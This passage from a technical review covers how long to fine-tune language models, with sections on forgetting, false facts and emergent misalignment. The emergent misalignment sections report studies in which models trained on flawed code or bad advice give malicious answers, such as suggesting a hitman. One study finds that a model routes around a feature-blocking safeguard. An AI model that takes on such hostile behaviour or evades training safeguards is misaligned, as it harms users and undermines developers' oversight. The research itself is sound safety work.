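| Training the attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |

Self-distillation kept accuracy on old facts within about two points of its 93% peak, with little loss in learning new ones. Penalties on the weights protected old facts much less, probably because they restrict all weight changes equally, whether or not those changes affect the answers to old questions. Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, protected old facts even better than self-distillation, but the model learned almost none of the new ones.

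### When old facts go first

Stopping early can protect old facts in these experiments because the model learns the answer format before it memorises many new facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found an order less favourable to early stopping. They trained a small model, with 44 million weights, from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and a university. They then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people.

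False confidence appeared before fine-tuning began. A model that knows nothing about a person should spread its probability over the possible answers. With 200 equally likely universities, that gives a loss of $\ln 200$, or about 5.3. As soon as the model started to learn facts about the people in its training data, its average loss on people it had never seen rose above this no-knowledge level, which means it gave too much probability to wrong answers. It was still less confident in these answers than in those about people it had learned about.

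During fine-tuning, the model's performance on the people it had seen in pretraining collapsed within the first few hundred updates, while it learned about the new people much more slowly. Early stopping would not help here, because an early checkpoint has lost many old facts and gained few new ones. When Zucchet and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model on people it had seen only rarely in pretraining, performance did not collapse, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to almost 70%.

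The model was tiny, which limits how far these results apply to larger ones. The biographies also had the same format in both stages, so the model didn't have to learn a new format before learning the new facts.

Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data, a method called replay, reduced the final damage but didn't prevent the initial collapse. Replay worked better in newer studies. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), a mix with only 10% replay data preserved a substantial amount of old knowledge, and replay was more effective when it covered a wider range of facts. In a toy experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replaying text the model had generated itself eliminated forgetting.

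Damage can also come early in larger models. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on the birth year, death year, major and university of invented people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about these attributes. In each experiment, all the questions about one attribute were about people absent from the earlier training, and the other questions were about people included in it.

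On that attribute, the model was far less accurate about other people it knew than a comparison model trained only on known facts. The relative gap in accuracy was 52% after one epoch, 53% after five and 49% after 20. Meanwhile, the share of new facts it had memorised rose from about half after three epochs to more than 95% after 20. The damage was therefore not proportional to the number of new facts learned, contrary to what Gekhman and colleagues' formula would suggest, and stopping after one epoch would not have prevented it.

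Part of the gap may arise because only the comparison model trained on known answers about that attribute. When the data kept some of those known answers, accuracy fell slowly at first as the share of new facts grew, but it fell steeply when the researchers removed the known answers.

Some of the lost facts were still in the model. Dang and colleagues trained a model on new facts and then, at the end of the run, on known facts that made up 20% of the data. The model then recalled test facts that appeared in neither part almost as accurately as a model trained only on known facts. It must have kept these facts but lost the ability to retrieve them reliably. *InstructReplay* (2026), a study of how factual fine-tuning worsens general behaviour, likewise describes forgetting as often a change in how a model responds rather than a loss of ability.

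The studies give different explanations for the damage. Dang and colleagues found that their model paid less attention to the person's name after learning new facts. Zucchet and colleagues found that their model's attention patterns barely changed, and they attribute the damage to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and appear to store many of the facts.

### Facts in ordinary training data

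Most fine-tuning data contains some facts in its responses, even though it is not a list of facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained their smallest model for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and tested it after each epoch on held-out facts that it had known well before fine-tuning.

| Epoch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 86.9% | 80.3% | 79.5% |
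| Self-distillation | 82.1% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

With standard fine-tuning, factual accuracy peaked at epoch 3 and fell seven points by epoch 5, within the conventional range of two to five epochs. A grader rated the model's responses highest at epoch 4, so a developer who stopped training based on response quality would have kept a checkpoint that had already lost most of those seven points. However, the fall amounts to only 17 of the test's 229 questions in one run, and the final model was less than three points below its starting accuracy.

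Unknown facts seem to be common in such data. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in about 3,500 human-written responses against a model with 4 billion weights. The model could not consistently recall about a fifth of the claims that depended on stored knowledge.

They then built three versions of the training data, in which 100%, 50% or none of these claims were known to the model, and had the fine-tuned models write 500 short biographies. The share of claims that matched the evidence was 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1%, respectively. The first model was more accurate partly because it declined to write 214 of the biographies, compared with 13 and 4 for the others. It also made fewer correct claims in total. The experiment did not vary the length of training, so it can't show whether a shorter run would have avoided the false claims.

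### What early stopping leaves unlearned

When early stopping protects old knowledge, it does so by leaving new facts unlearned. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, the model at its best epoch had memorised only a small fraction of the unknown facts in its training data. This doesn't matter if the developer wants to teach a format or a tone and the unknown facts are in the data by accident. But it defeats the purpose if the data is meant to teach new facts, such as the details of a company's products. For that, Becker and colleagues consider continued pretraining or retrieval (looking up relevant documents and adding them to the prompt) more suitable.

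A developer who doesn't need the new facts can also delete them from the dataset, and then doesn't have to find the right moment to stop. Deletion helps most when a dataset mixes many tasks, because each may have a different best epoch. But the developer must first find out which facts are new to the model, and generating 170 answers per question to do this takes a lot of compute.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown questions but changing their answers to "I don't know". Accuracy on the test questions that the model chose to answer was 61.8% both at the best epoch and after 50 epochs. However, the share of questions it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%, so correct answers fell from 36.3% to 34.4% of all test questions, less than half of the fall with the original answers. Even at its best epoch, the model gave fewer correct answers than the 43.0% it reached with the original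 data, because it declined some questions that it could have answered.

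## Checkpoint studies of emergent misalignment: does stopping early prevent it?

### From flawed code to bad behaviour

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow, flawed task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to 6,000 coding requests. Every answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and also gave malicious answers to everyday questions. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, for example, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned (harmful or hostile to people), compared with none of the original model's.

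The flawed code alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause emergent misalignment. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the intent that the training answers seem to imply.

Stopping early can prevent emergent misalignment only if the model learns the task before it develops the bad behaviour, so that some checkpoint in between has one without the other. If they develop together, every checkpoint that has learned the task will also be misaligned.

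### Thirteen models trained on insecure code

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, argue that models usually learn the fine-tuning task before they become misaligned. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure code. Any fine-tuning can make a model's behaviour somewhat worse, so they also trained a copy of each model on secure code for comparison.

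Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 for fully aligned. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship", while the insecure-code version described threatening the person with a gun. The size of the effect is the difference between the two average scores,

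$$\Delta = \bar{s}_{\text{secure}} - \bar{s}_{\text{insecure}},$$

and Schreiber and Goldstein counted a run as misaligned if this difference was statistically significant.

GPT-4o showed clear emergent misalignment. Most of the 12 open models were trained twice, with different random seeds, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) were misaligned both times. Three others were misaligned in one of their two runs. In total, seven of the 23 open-model runs showed misalignment, and six of those seven results remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

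For each affected run, Schreiber and Goldstein found the latest checkpoint at which the difference was not significant. They then measured how much of the task the model had learned by that point, on a scale from 0% (the original model's tendency to write insecure code) to 100% (the fully trained model's tendency).

| Run | Share of task learned | Latest checkpoint with no significant misalignment |
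|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 100% | update 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 100% | update 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 98.5% | update 36 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 96.6% | update 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 93.3% | update 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 87.2% | update 28 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 75.1% | update 12 |

In five of the seven runs, the chosen checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%.

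### Overtraining within a single epoch

The word "overtrained" in Schreiber and Goldstein's title refers to updates made after the model has nearly learned the task, not to repeated passes over the data. Every model trained for just one epoch, seeing each of the 5,400 examples once, which took 43 updates at a batch size of 128.

A developer therefore can't use these results to choose between two epochs and five, because even a two-epoch run would go past every checkpoint in the table. Stopping DeepSeek-V3.1 at update 8 means training it on about 1,000 examples and leaving the other 4,400 unused. A smaller dataset might have had much the same effect.

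The usual rule of stopping when validation loss starts to rise probably wouldn't have helped either. Validation loss normally keeps falling while a model is seeing new examples, and in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments on customer tasks it didn't start to rise until about the second epoch. To catch the misalignment early, a developer would have to test the model's general behaviour several times within the first epoch.

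Schreiber and Goldstein's method also requires a second model trained on a clean version of the same data. A developer who had that clean version would normally train on it instead. A developer who doesn't know the data is flawed could compare each checkpoint with the original model, but would then have to judge how much of any decline is a normal effect of fine-tuning.

### How strong is the evidence for a safe window?

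A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In one Llama-3.1-70B run, the final model scored 0.99 points below its secure-code counterpart, but the run counted as unaffected because the p-value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold. A Qwen3-235B run with a difference of 1.02 points counted as misaligned. By this standard, a "safe" checkpoint could be about as misaligned as a model that failed the test.

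Searching backwards for the first checkpoint that passes a misalignment test raises the chance of accepting a misaligned one. Suppose that four checkpoints in a row are slightly misaligned and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting it in each. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the four passes, and that the search therefore accepts a misaligned checkpoint, is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%.

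Noisy scoring also makes real differences harder to detect. When a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 100 of the completions, its agreement with Claude Haiku 4.5 was only moderate (0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, slightly below the conventional minimum of 0.67). This weakens the claim that early checkpoints are safe more than the claim that late ones are misaligned, because random scoring errors are more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

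DeepSeek-V3.1 is the most convincing case for early stopping. In the run with seed 100, the difference stayed near zero until update 8 and then grew sharply, and the other run gave the same stopping point. But for Qwen3-235B, the only other model affected in both runs, the safe checkpoint moved from update 24 to update 12 with a different seed, and the share of the task learned fell from 97% to 75%, so a developer can't find a good stopping point once and reuse it. One early-stopped model still behaved much like the fully trained one under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

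Betley and colleagues saw a similar delay but were more doubtful about early stopping. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on either secure or insecure code, with five seeds each, and tested it every 10 updates. The two groups began to differ in general behaviour after about 40 updates, by which point they already differed in the code they wrote. But the models kept getting better at the coding task, so stopping at update 40 would have missed some of that improvement.

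The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Betley and colleagues trained for one epoch of a little over 300 updates, so 40 updates covered roughly 800 examples, close to the about 1,000 that DeepSeek-V3.1 had seen at its last safe checkpoint. The results differ mainly in how much of the task a model has learned by that point.

### Bad advice leaves less room

Stopping early worked much less well when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned. One had no safe checkpoint, and the other 11 had to stop within the first four updates. By then, training loss had fallen by an average of only 39% of its eventual drop, and by no more than 72% in any model.

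Schreiber and Goldstein's explanation is that medical advice is closer in meaning to the test sentences, many of which concern safety and harm. A model that has learned to give reckless advice about patients may score badly on these sentences simply because it has learned its task. Insecure code has less in common with the test sentences, so performance on the task and performance on the test can more easily change at different times.

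Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. After medical training, seven of the 12 models did significantly worse on it. They report that stopping early avoided the decline in 67% of cases (four of six models) while keeping at least 90% of the progress in training loss. This leaves out the seventh model, which had no safe checkpoint. Including it lowers the rate to four of seven, or 57%.

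After training on insecure code, 13 runs did worse on TruthfulQA, and 11 of them had a safe checkpoint with at least 93% of the task learned. In two of those 11, the safe checkpoint was at update 40, almost at the end of the epoch. Their decline became significant only in the last few updates, so it could easily be noise. Early stopping failed in the other two runs, where the models had learned only 6% and 0% of the task at their last safe checkpoints.

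Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found little room to separate learning the training data from becoming misaligned. Across several models and datasets, misalignment mostly grew as training loss fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several kinds of learning-rate schedule, looking for a run that had learned the data at least as well as another but behaved better. The largest advantage they found shrank as they added test questions, so the apparent advantage on a small test was mostly chance.

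### A lower learning rate for GPT-4o

OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give Schreiber and Goldstein access to checkpoints from partway through a run, so they couldn't stop GPT-4o early. Instead, they trained it at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The difference from the secure-code model fell 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, while GPT-4o kept 97.7% of its task performance.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one learning rate, and some misalignment remained. The size of the reduction is also uncertain. Elsewhere, Schreiber and Goldstein put GPT-4o's original difference on the same test at 13.4 percentage points, which would be 1.34 on the ten-point scale. If that is the right baseline, the lower learning rate removed about 58% of the effect.

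### Does a second epoch make it worse?

In *Emergent Misalignment*, presented at a conference in 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported that training on the flawed examples for several epochs instead of one did not increase the effect, although a larger dataset did. In the later article, Betley and colleagues gave the model pairs of answers, such as talking to a husband about one's problems or hiring a hitman, and measured the probability it assigned to the bad one. This probability rose during the first epoch and then levelled off.

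If this holds for other models, the number of different flawed examples matters more than the number of passes. Cutting a run from five epochs to two would then help little, because most of the damage would have happened in the first epoch. But the evidence for the plateau comes from one model choosing between prepared answers, so it doesn't rule out changes in what a model writes freely.

Extra epochs did matter in an experiment that tried to block the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. After one epoch, 40% of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned, compared with none before training. (Schreiber and Goldstein found no effect in this model after training on insecure code, so their count of two models in 12 says little about other kinds of flawed data.)

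Ustaomeroglu and Qu then looked for internal features, patterns of activity inside the network, that control the bad behaviour. They chose 20 features by strengthening or weakening them one at a time and checking whether this could make the original model misaligned and the misaligned model behave better. During a new fine-tuning run, they penalised changes in these features towards misalignment. For features that grow stronger in a misaligned model, the loss was

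$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\left(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\right)^2,$$

where $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Features that grow weaker had the same penalty in the opposite direction.

Over one epoch, a moderate penalty cut misalignment from 40% to 21%, and a very large one cut it to 2.8%, although 12% of the answers were then incoherent. When training continued, misalignment gradually returned, even with large penalties. In one run it reached about 32% after two epochs.

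The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not come back. The model seems to have used other features that had the same effect. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the retrained model's internal state at the blocked layer with the original model's state as it wrote each token, the misalignment disappeared, so the source of the misalignment must have been at that layer or earlier. Misalignment stayed lower when they blocked additional features found in the retrained model, but they had to know which features to add.

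This is consistent with the plateau that Betley and colleagues found. Without a penalty, the model can become misaligned quickly, so a second epoch may add little. A penalty means that misalignment takes longer to develop by another route, and extra epochs provide that time. A developer who tests a safeguard over one epoch therefore can't assume that it will hold over three. The longer runs used a constant learning rate, which made side effects worse in Ren and colleagues' reasoning experiments, so misalignment might return more slowly with a decaying rate.

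### False answers before malicious ones

If one kind of bad behaviour reliably appears before another, it could serve as a warning to stop training. Park, Chauhan and Liu (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data. Each dataset came in normal, mildly flawed and strongly flawed versions. They saved a checkpoint every two updates and had GPT-4.1-mini score the model from 0 to 100 for made-up claims and for malice.

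With flawed medical data, false answers increased from the second update. Malicious answers began to appear at updates 14 to 16, 3% to 4% of the way through training. By update 20, the malice score was 31 with mildly flawed data and 47 with strongly flawed data. This agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that medical data leaves very little time to stop.

The first signs of false answers appeared about 12 to 14 updates before the first signs of malicious behaviour. Park and colleagues describe false answers as an early warning that comes 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour, which is 36 to 44 updates at two updates per checkpoint. That can't be the gap between the first signs of each, because malicious behaviour had appeared by update 16.

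A rise in false answers is also an unreliable warning. With flawed mathematical data, the score for false answers rose above 60 while the malice score stayed below 1, so a developer who stopped at the first false answers would have wrongly expected malicious behaviour. False answers can also increase because a model is memorising new facts. In the medical runs, the training data consisted of bad answers, so an early rise in false answers may mostly show that the model was learning what it was taught. Park and colleagues did not test whether stopping at the warning would have prevented the malicious behaviour.

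A developer who notices the problem too late to prevent it may still be able to repair the model. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made models misaligned by training them on narrow sets of bad responses, such as medical advice or summaries of financial texts, and then fine-tuned them on good ones. In most cases this brought misalignment close to zero, even when the good responses were for a different kind of task.

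## How long published models are fine-tuned and how the stopping point is chosen

### Epochs in published recipes

The experiments described so far varied the length of fine-tuning. A developer who releases a model has to choose one length, and published choices range from two epochs to at least sixteen.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, including reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose developers also fine-tuned six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on 800,000 examples. *s1* (2025) selected just 1,000 reasoning examples from a pool of 59,000, and *m1* (2025) reused s1's training settings for medical questions. The table also includes InstructGPT and LIMA, two earlier models that were trained for many epochs.

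| Model | Epochs | Examples | Examples × epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 2 | 2,268,000 | 4.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | 2–3 | 800,000 | 1.6–2.4 million |
| m1, larger dataset | 5 | 23,000 | 115,000 |
| s1 | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| LIMA | 15 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| InstructGPT | 16 | about 13,000 | about 208,000 |

Developers with millions of examples use few epochs, but their runs are by far the longest. Training s1 for five epochs on 1,000 examples with a batch size of 16 takes about 313 updates. The distilled DeepSeek models, with a batch size of 64, took 25,000 to 37,500 updates. The developers of m1 used the same five-epoch recipe for 1,000 and 23,000 examples, so the larger run was 23 times as long.

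The same problem can also appear many times within one epoch. About a third of the training examples in *Olmo 3* are solutions to mathematics problems from an existing dataset that has 16 solutions to each problem. Over two epochs, the model can see the same problem 32 times, but each solution only twice. In Sheikh's experiments, repeating problems with different solutions was much less harmful than repeating the same text.

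Some reports measure length in tokens, which readers can convert to epochs only if they know the size of the dataset. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives both epochs and tokens for two runs. Each lasted three epochs, which came to about 47 billion tokens in one and 167 billion in the other. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a round of fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, meant to close gaps that testing had revealed. Its largest model, with 375 billion weights, trained on 280 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and on 50 billion more while the rate fell to a tenth of its peak.

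Even if we had an epoch count for every Llama 3 run, it would leave out much of the training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes several rounds of fine-tuning for coding, in which the model from each round generated better training data for the next.

### What a recipe can show

A published recipe shows what the developers chose, but seldom whether they tried anything else. The Olmo 3 team trained all their models for two epochs "to avoid overfitting". They then compared several learning rates, but trained every candidate for the same number of epochs, so the comparison doesn't show that a third epoch would have made the models worse.

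Some epoch counts come from earlier work. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) uses three epochs because an earlier paper found that three gave the best results. It uses a smaller batch size than that paper to save compute, however, so each epoch contains more updates. The first *OLMo* (2024) also used three epochs, but chose that number through small pilot experiments. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used training library, has long defaulted to three epochs with no validation during training.

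There is some indirect evidence on whether two epochs were enough for Olmo 3, because Kopiczko and colleagues drew their main training examples from its dataset and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-weight pretrained model. These are their results for 16 epochs on 3,200 examples, next to those of the official model after its fine-tuning stage:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 epochs on 3,200 examples | 42.3% | 39.2% | 34.0% |
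| 2 epochs on 2.27 million examples | 69.6% | 57.6% | 45.8% |

The official run processed almost 90 times as many examples, counting repeats, and included solutions longer than the 10,000-token limit that Kopiczko and colleagues set. Many passes over a small sample clearly didn't match two passes over the full dataset, but the comparison doesn't show what effect a third pass over the full dataset would have had.

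Olmo 3's developers found that further fine-tuning on solutions from another model, Qwen3-32B, made their fine-tuned reasoning model worse. They took this as a sign that the model had learned nearly all it could by imitation. This makes it less likely that the original run was much too short, although training on new solutions from a different teacher is not the same as training for a third epoch.

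### Examples that short schedules leave unlearned

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, looked for training examples that a model still gets wrong after fine-tuning. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the original response as the right option, and counted it as unlearned if the model never chose that option in five attempts. On average, 15.3% of the examples in ten datasets were unlearned, even though the training loss had levelled off.

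This figure probably includes some examples that the model had partly learned. A model that guesses at random among four options will miss all five times in 24% of cases ($0.75^5$). The model had also been trained to write responses, not to choose between them.

Xue and colleagues tested whether some of these failures came from stopping too soon. Instead of fixing the number of epochs, they started with one and added another as long as validation performance improved. On four classification datasets of 50,000 to 433,000 examples, including news topics and film reviews, this raised the accuracy of Qwen-7B from 88.2% to 90.1%. Three other models gained 1.8 or 1.9 percentage points.

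The result suggests that a fixed schedule can be too short even for a large dataset. Xue and colleagues attribute the gain to rare and complex patterns that need more training, but overall accuracy doesn't show which examples improved. A longer fixed schedule might have worked equally well. Their rule stops training at the first epoch without an improvement, so even a brief setback ends the run. Stollenwerk's adaptive method instead keeps training while the learning rate falls.

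More epochs helped much less where the model lacked the necessary knowledge. On medical, legal, technical and financial questions, going from two epochs to ten raised accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.4 points. Further pretraining on relevant documents before the fine-tuning raised it by 7.9 to 8.7 points. However, when Xue and colleagues applied this further pretraining to another model, OLMo2-7B, its scores fell on all six general tests.

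Models can also fail to learn examples because of the order of the data. When a model was trained on several summarisation datasets in sequence, its summaries matched the references less well on the first tenth of the data (a word-overlap score of 0.41) than on the last tenth (0.61). Shuffling the data and repeating examples from datasets where accuracy had dropped raised the first score to 0.53 and barely changed the second. If a model has not learned some examples, it is therefore worth checking for missing knowledge and bad ordering before adding epochs.

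### Five signals for stopping

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a fixed number can watch one or more of these signals.

| Signal | Cost | What it misses | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Low; the model only scores existing responses | Whether the model's own answers are right | Tasks that use the probabilities; choosing a learning rate |
| Task score | High for long answers, which the model must write and someone must grade | Forgetting and bad behaviour elsewhere | A model with one narrow job |
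| Token accuracy on the training set | Almost nothing | Any harm outside the training data | Repeated training on long reasoning examples |
| General-ability test | Moderate to high, depending on answer length | Abilities that the test doesn't cover | An assistant whose instructions will vary |
| Tests for unwanted behaviour | High; often needs a judge and a comparison model | Behaviour that nobody thought to test | Data of doubtful quality; any model the public will use |

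As in O'Neill and colleagues' one-epoch runs, validation loss was a good guide to the learning rate in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026). The researchers trained a Llama model for three epochs at each of three rates. The model solved 9.8% of test problems within 16 attempts when its validation loss was 0.166, 8.0% when it was 0.175 and 2.2% when it was 0.247.

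Choosing the epoch by validation loss can end training very early. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) fine-tuned models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and kept the epoch with the lowest validation loss, which was the first in every run. The learning rate was constant, so an unfinished decay schedule doesn't explain this result. However, O'Neill and colleagues' findings on customer tasks suggest that the first epoch may not have given the best responses.

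Measuring task scores takes a lot of compute, mainly because reasoning models generate such long outputs. The Olmo 3 team used 10% to 20% of their compute for evaluation while developing their recipe. Token accuracy, the signal Kopiczko and colleagues suggest, takes far less compute to measure. But it can only rise as the model memorises, so it can't be used to detect forgetting or new unwanted behaviours.

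A general-ability test may reveal a problem that training for fewer epochs wouldn't fix. When the Llama 3 team fine-tuned only on short texts, the model got significantly worse at handling long ones. This could easily have gone unnoticed on benchmarks with short prompts. The team fixed it by making 0.1% of the data long examples.

Tests for unwanted behaviour may have to start within the first epoch, as Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments showed.

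Developers can also choose a checkpoint in stages. The Olmo 3 team used benchmarks to shortlist checkpoints trained at different learning rates, then tested the shortlisted ones on a set of questions and judged the answers by hand. For the final reasoning model with 32 billion weights, they averaged the weights of two checkpoints instead of picking one.

### When two signals disagree

Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with the same number of updates in two of their runs, which show that the choice of stopping point depends on the goal.

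| | 8 epochs on 6,400 examples | 16 epochs on 3,200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy on the training set | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| Average accuracy on AIME and GPQA | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| Average share solved in at least one attempt | 50.3% | 50.7% |

The 8-epoch model is better for solving new problems because it has higher accuracy, which measures that ability directly. A developer who trains until token accuracy is close to 100% would choose the 16-epoch model instead.

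Now suppose that a company wants its model to reproduce approved legal wording exactly, and that each approved answer is 200 tokens long. If the model always writes its most probable token, it will reproduce an answer perfectly only if it ranks all 200 tokens first. If errors were independent and equally likely at every token, the chances at the two levels of token accuracy would be

$$0.961^{200} \approx 0.0004 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.999^{200} \approx 0.82.$$

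For this goal, token accuracy differs by less than four percentage points between a model that almost never succeeds and one that usually does. The company should choose the longer training, even though it would make the model worse at new problems.

The 16-epoch model's slight lead in the last row of the table is weak evidence that it is better for a user who can make several attempts and check the answers. The lead comes entirely from GPQA, where the 16-epoch model solved 68.7% of questions at least once in four attempts and the 8-epoch model solved 64.1%. Guessing four times among four options would succeed 68.4% of the time. On AIME, where guessing hardly helps, the models tied in one year and the 8-epoch model solved one more problem in the other.

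### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) followed a common practice in fine-tuning small models on grade-school mathematics for two epochs and keeping the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on 200 held-out problems. The more checkpoints a developer compares this way, the more likely it is that the chosen one scored highest by chance.

If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 200 problems has a standard error $\sigma$ of 3.5 percentage points. Suppose that ten checkpoints are equally good. The best score will exceed the true accuracy by about

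$$1.54\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

on average, where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The correlation $\rho$ is there because all the checkpoints answer the same questions and tend to be lucky or unlucky together. With no correlation, the best score would be 5.4 points too high. With a correlation of 0.8, it would still be 2.4 points too high, which is more than many of the differences between epochs in the studies above.

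The researchers avoided reporting an inflated score by testing the chosen checkpoint on a separate test set. The choice of checkpoint can still come down to chance, as it largely did in the runs that Chang and colleagues studied.

When a model samples its answers at random, a second source of noise is the sampling itself. For $Q$ questions and $k$ answers to each, the standard error of the score is

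$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{Q}\left(B + \frac{W}{k}\right)},$$

where $B$ is the variance of the model's success rate between questions and $W$ is the average variance of a single answer to a given question. Take an AIME test with 30 problems, and suppose the model solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Then $B$ is 0.09 and $W$ is 0.15. With one answer per problem the standard error is 8.9 points, and with 64 answers it is 5.5 points.

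The extra answers help more if we only want to compare two checkpoints on these 30 problems. The sampling noise in each score falls from 7.1 points to 0.9. But we can't learn from more answers whether the better checkpoint would also score higher on 30 other problems. The DeepSeek-R1 team found that scores varied a lot between checkpoints when the model always chose its most probable token, and switched to sampling, with 64 answers per question on AIME and GPQA.

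The Olmo 3 team measured how much a model's scores vary across repeated runs of the same test. The standard deviation was about 1.5 points on GPQA, with one answer per question, and 0.5 points on AIME 2024, with 32 answers per question. So two checkpoints of equal ability could easily differ by three or four points on GPQA.

The most careful design uses separate data for each choice. In *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns models for tables of data, the researchers used one validation set to choose the checkpoint within each run and 32,000 other tasks to choose the learning rate. They then retrained the models on new data, chose the final checkpoints with another 3,200 tasks, and tested them on 32,000 more. They could generate as many tasks as they needed, but a developer with 1,000 examples has too few for this many splits and is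 probably better off comparing only a few checkpoints.

### The cost of extra epochs

Training cost grows in proportion to the number of epochs. In *Reasoning with OmniThought* (2025), training a model with 32 billion weights for five epochs took about 140 hours on 64 GPUs, or nearly 1,800 GPU-hours per epoch. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price that *DeepSeek-R1* assumes for a newer chip, an extra epoch would cost about $3,600. The model with 7 billion weights took 26 hours, or less than $700 per epoch at the same price.

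Finding the best number of epochs costs far more than training for one more. Separate runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, need 15 epochs of training in total. For the larger OmniThought model, this would cost about $54,000 before any testing, three times as much as the five-epoch run. That may be one reason so few reports compare different training lengths.

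A schedule like the one in *K2-Horizon* would make the comparison require less compute, because most of the run has a constant learning rate. Suppose a developer wants to compare decays that start after 200, 240 and 280 billion tokens, each lasting 50 billion. Three separate runs would process 870 billion tokens. A single main run with three branches would process 430 billion and produce three finished models.

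## Theory: why starting near the answer favours stopping early

### Gradient descent, one direction at a time

Sun and Raskutti explain why a few epochs are enough by building on a result that statisticians first proved for a much simpler model. That model's predictions are linear in its weights and it is trained to minimise squared error, so we can work out exactly what each step of gradient descent does.

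Suppose the training set has $n$ examples, and each label is the true value plus random noise. Let $y$ be the list of labels and $f_t$ the list of the model's predictions after $t$ steps, each computed from the whole training set. With a step size of $\eta$,

$$f_{t+1} = f_t - \eta K (f_t - y).$$

Each entry of the kernel matrix $K$ measures the similarity between two examples. If the entry is large, correcting the prediction for one example also moves the prediction for the other.

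The eigenvectors of $K$ are directions in which the predictions can move together. For film reviews, one direction might raise the predictions for all the positive reviews and lower those for the negative ones. Another might change only the predictions for two oddly worded reviews. Each direction has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, and gradient descent works on each direction independently. After $t$ steps, the share of the original gap between predictions and labels that remains is

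$$S_t = (1-\eta\lambda)^t.$$

The model therefore learns the directions with large eigenvalues first. After 44 steps, it has closed 99% of the gap in a direction with $\eta\lambda = 0.1$, but only 4% in a direction with $\eta\lambda = 0.001$.

Because the labels contain noise, closing the gap also means copying the noise. Suppose the model starts at a distance $d$ from the true values along some direction, and the noise in that direction has variance $v$. The expected squared error is then

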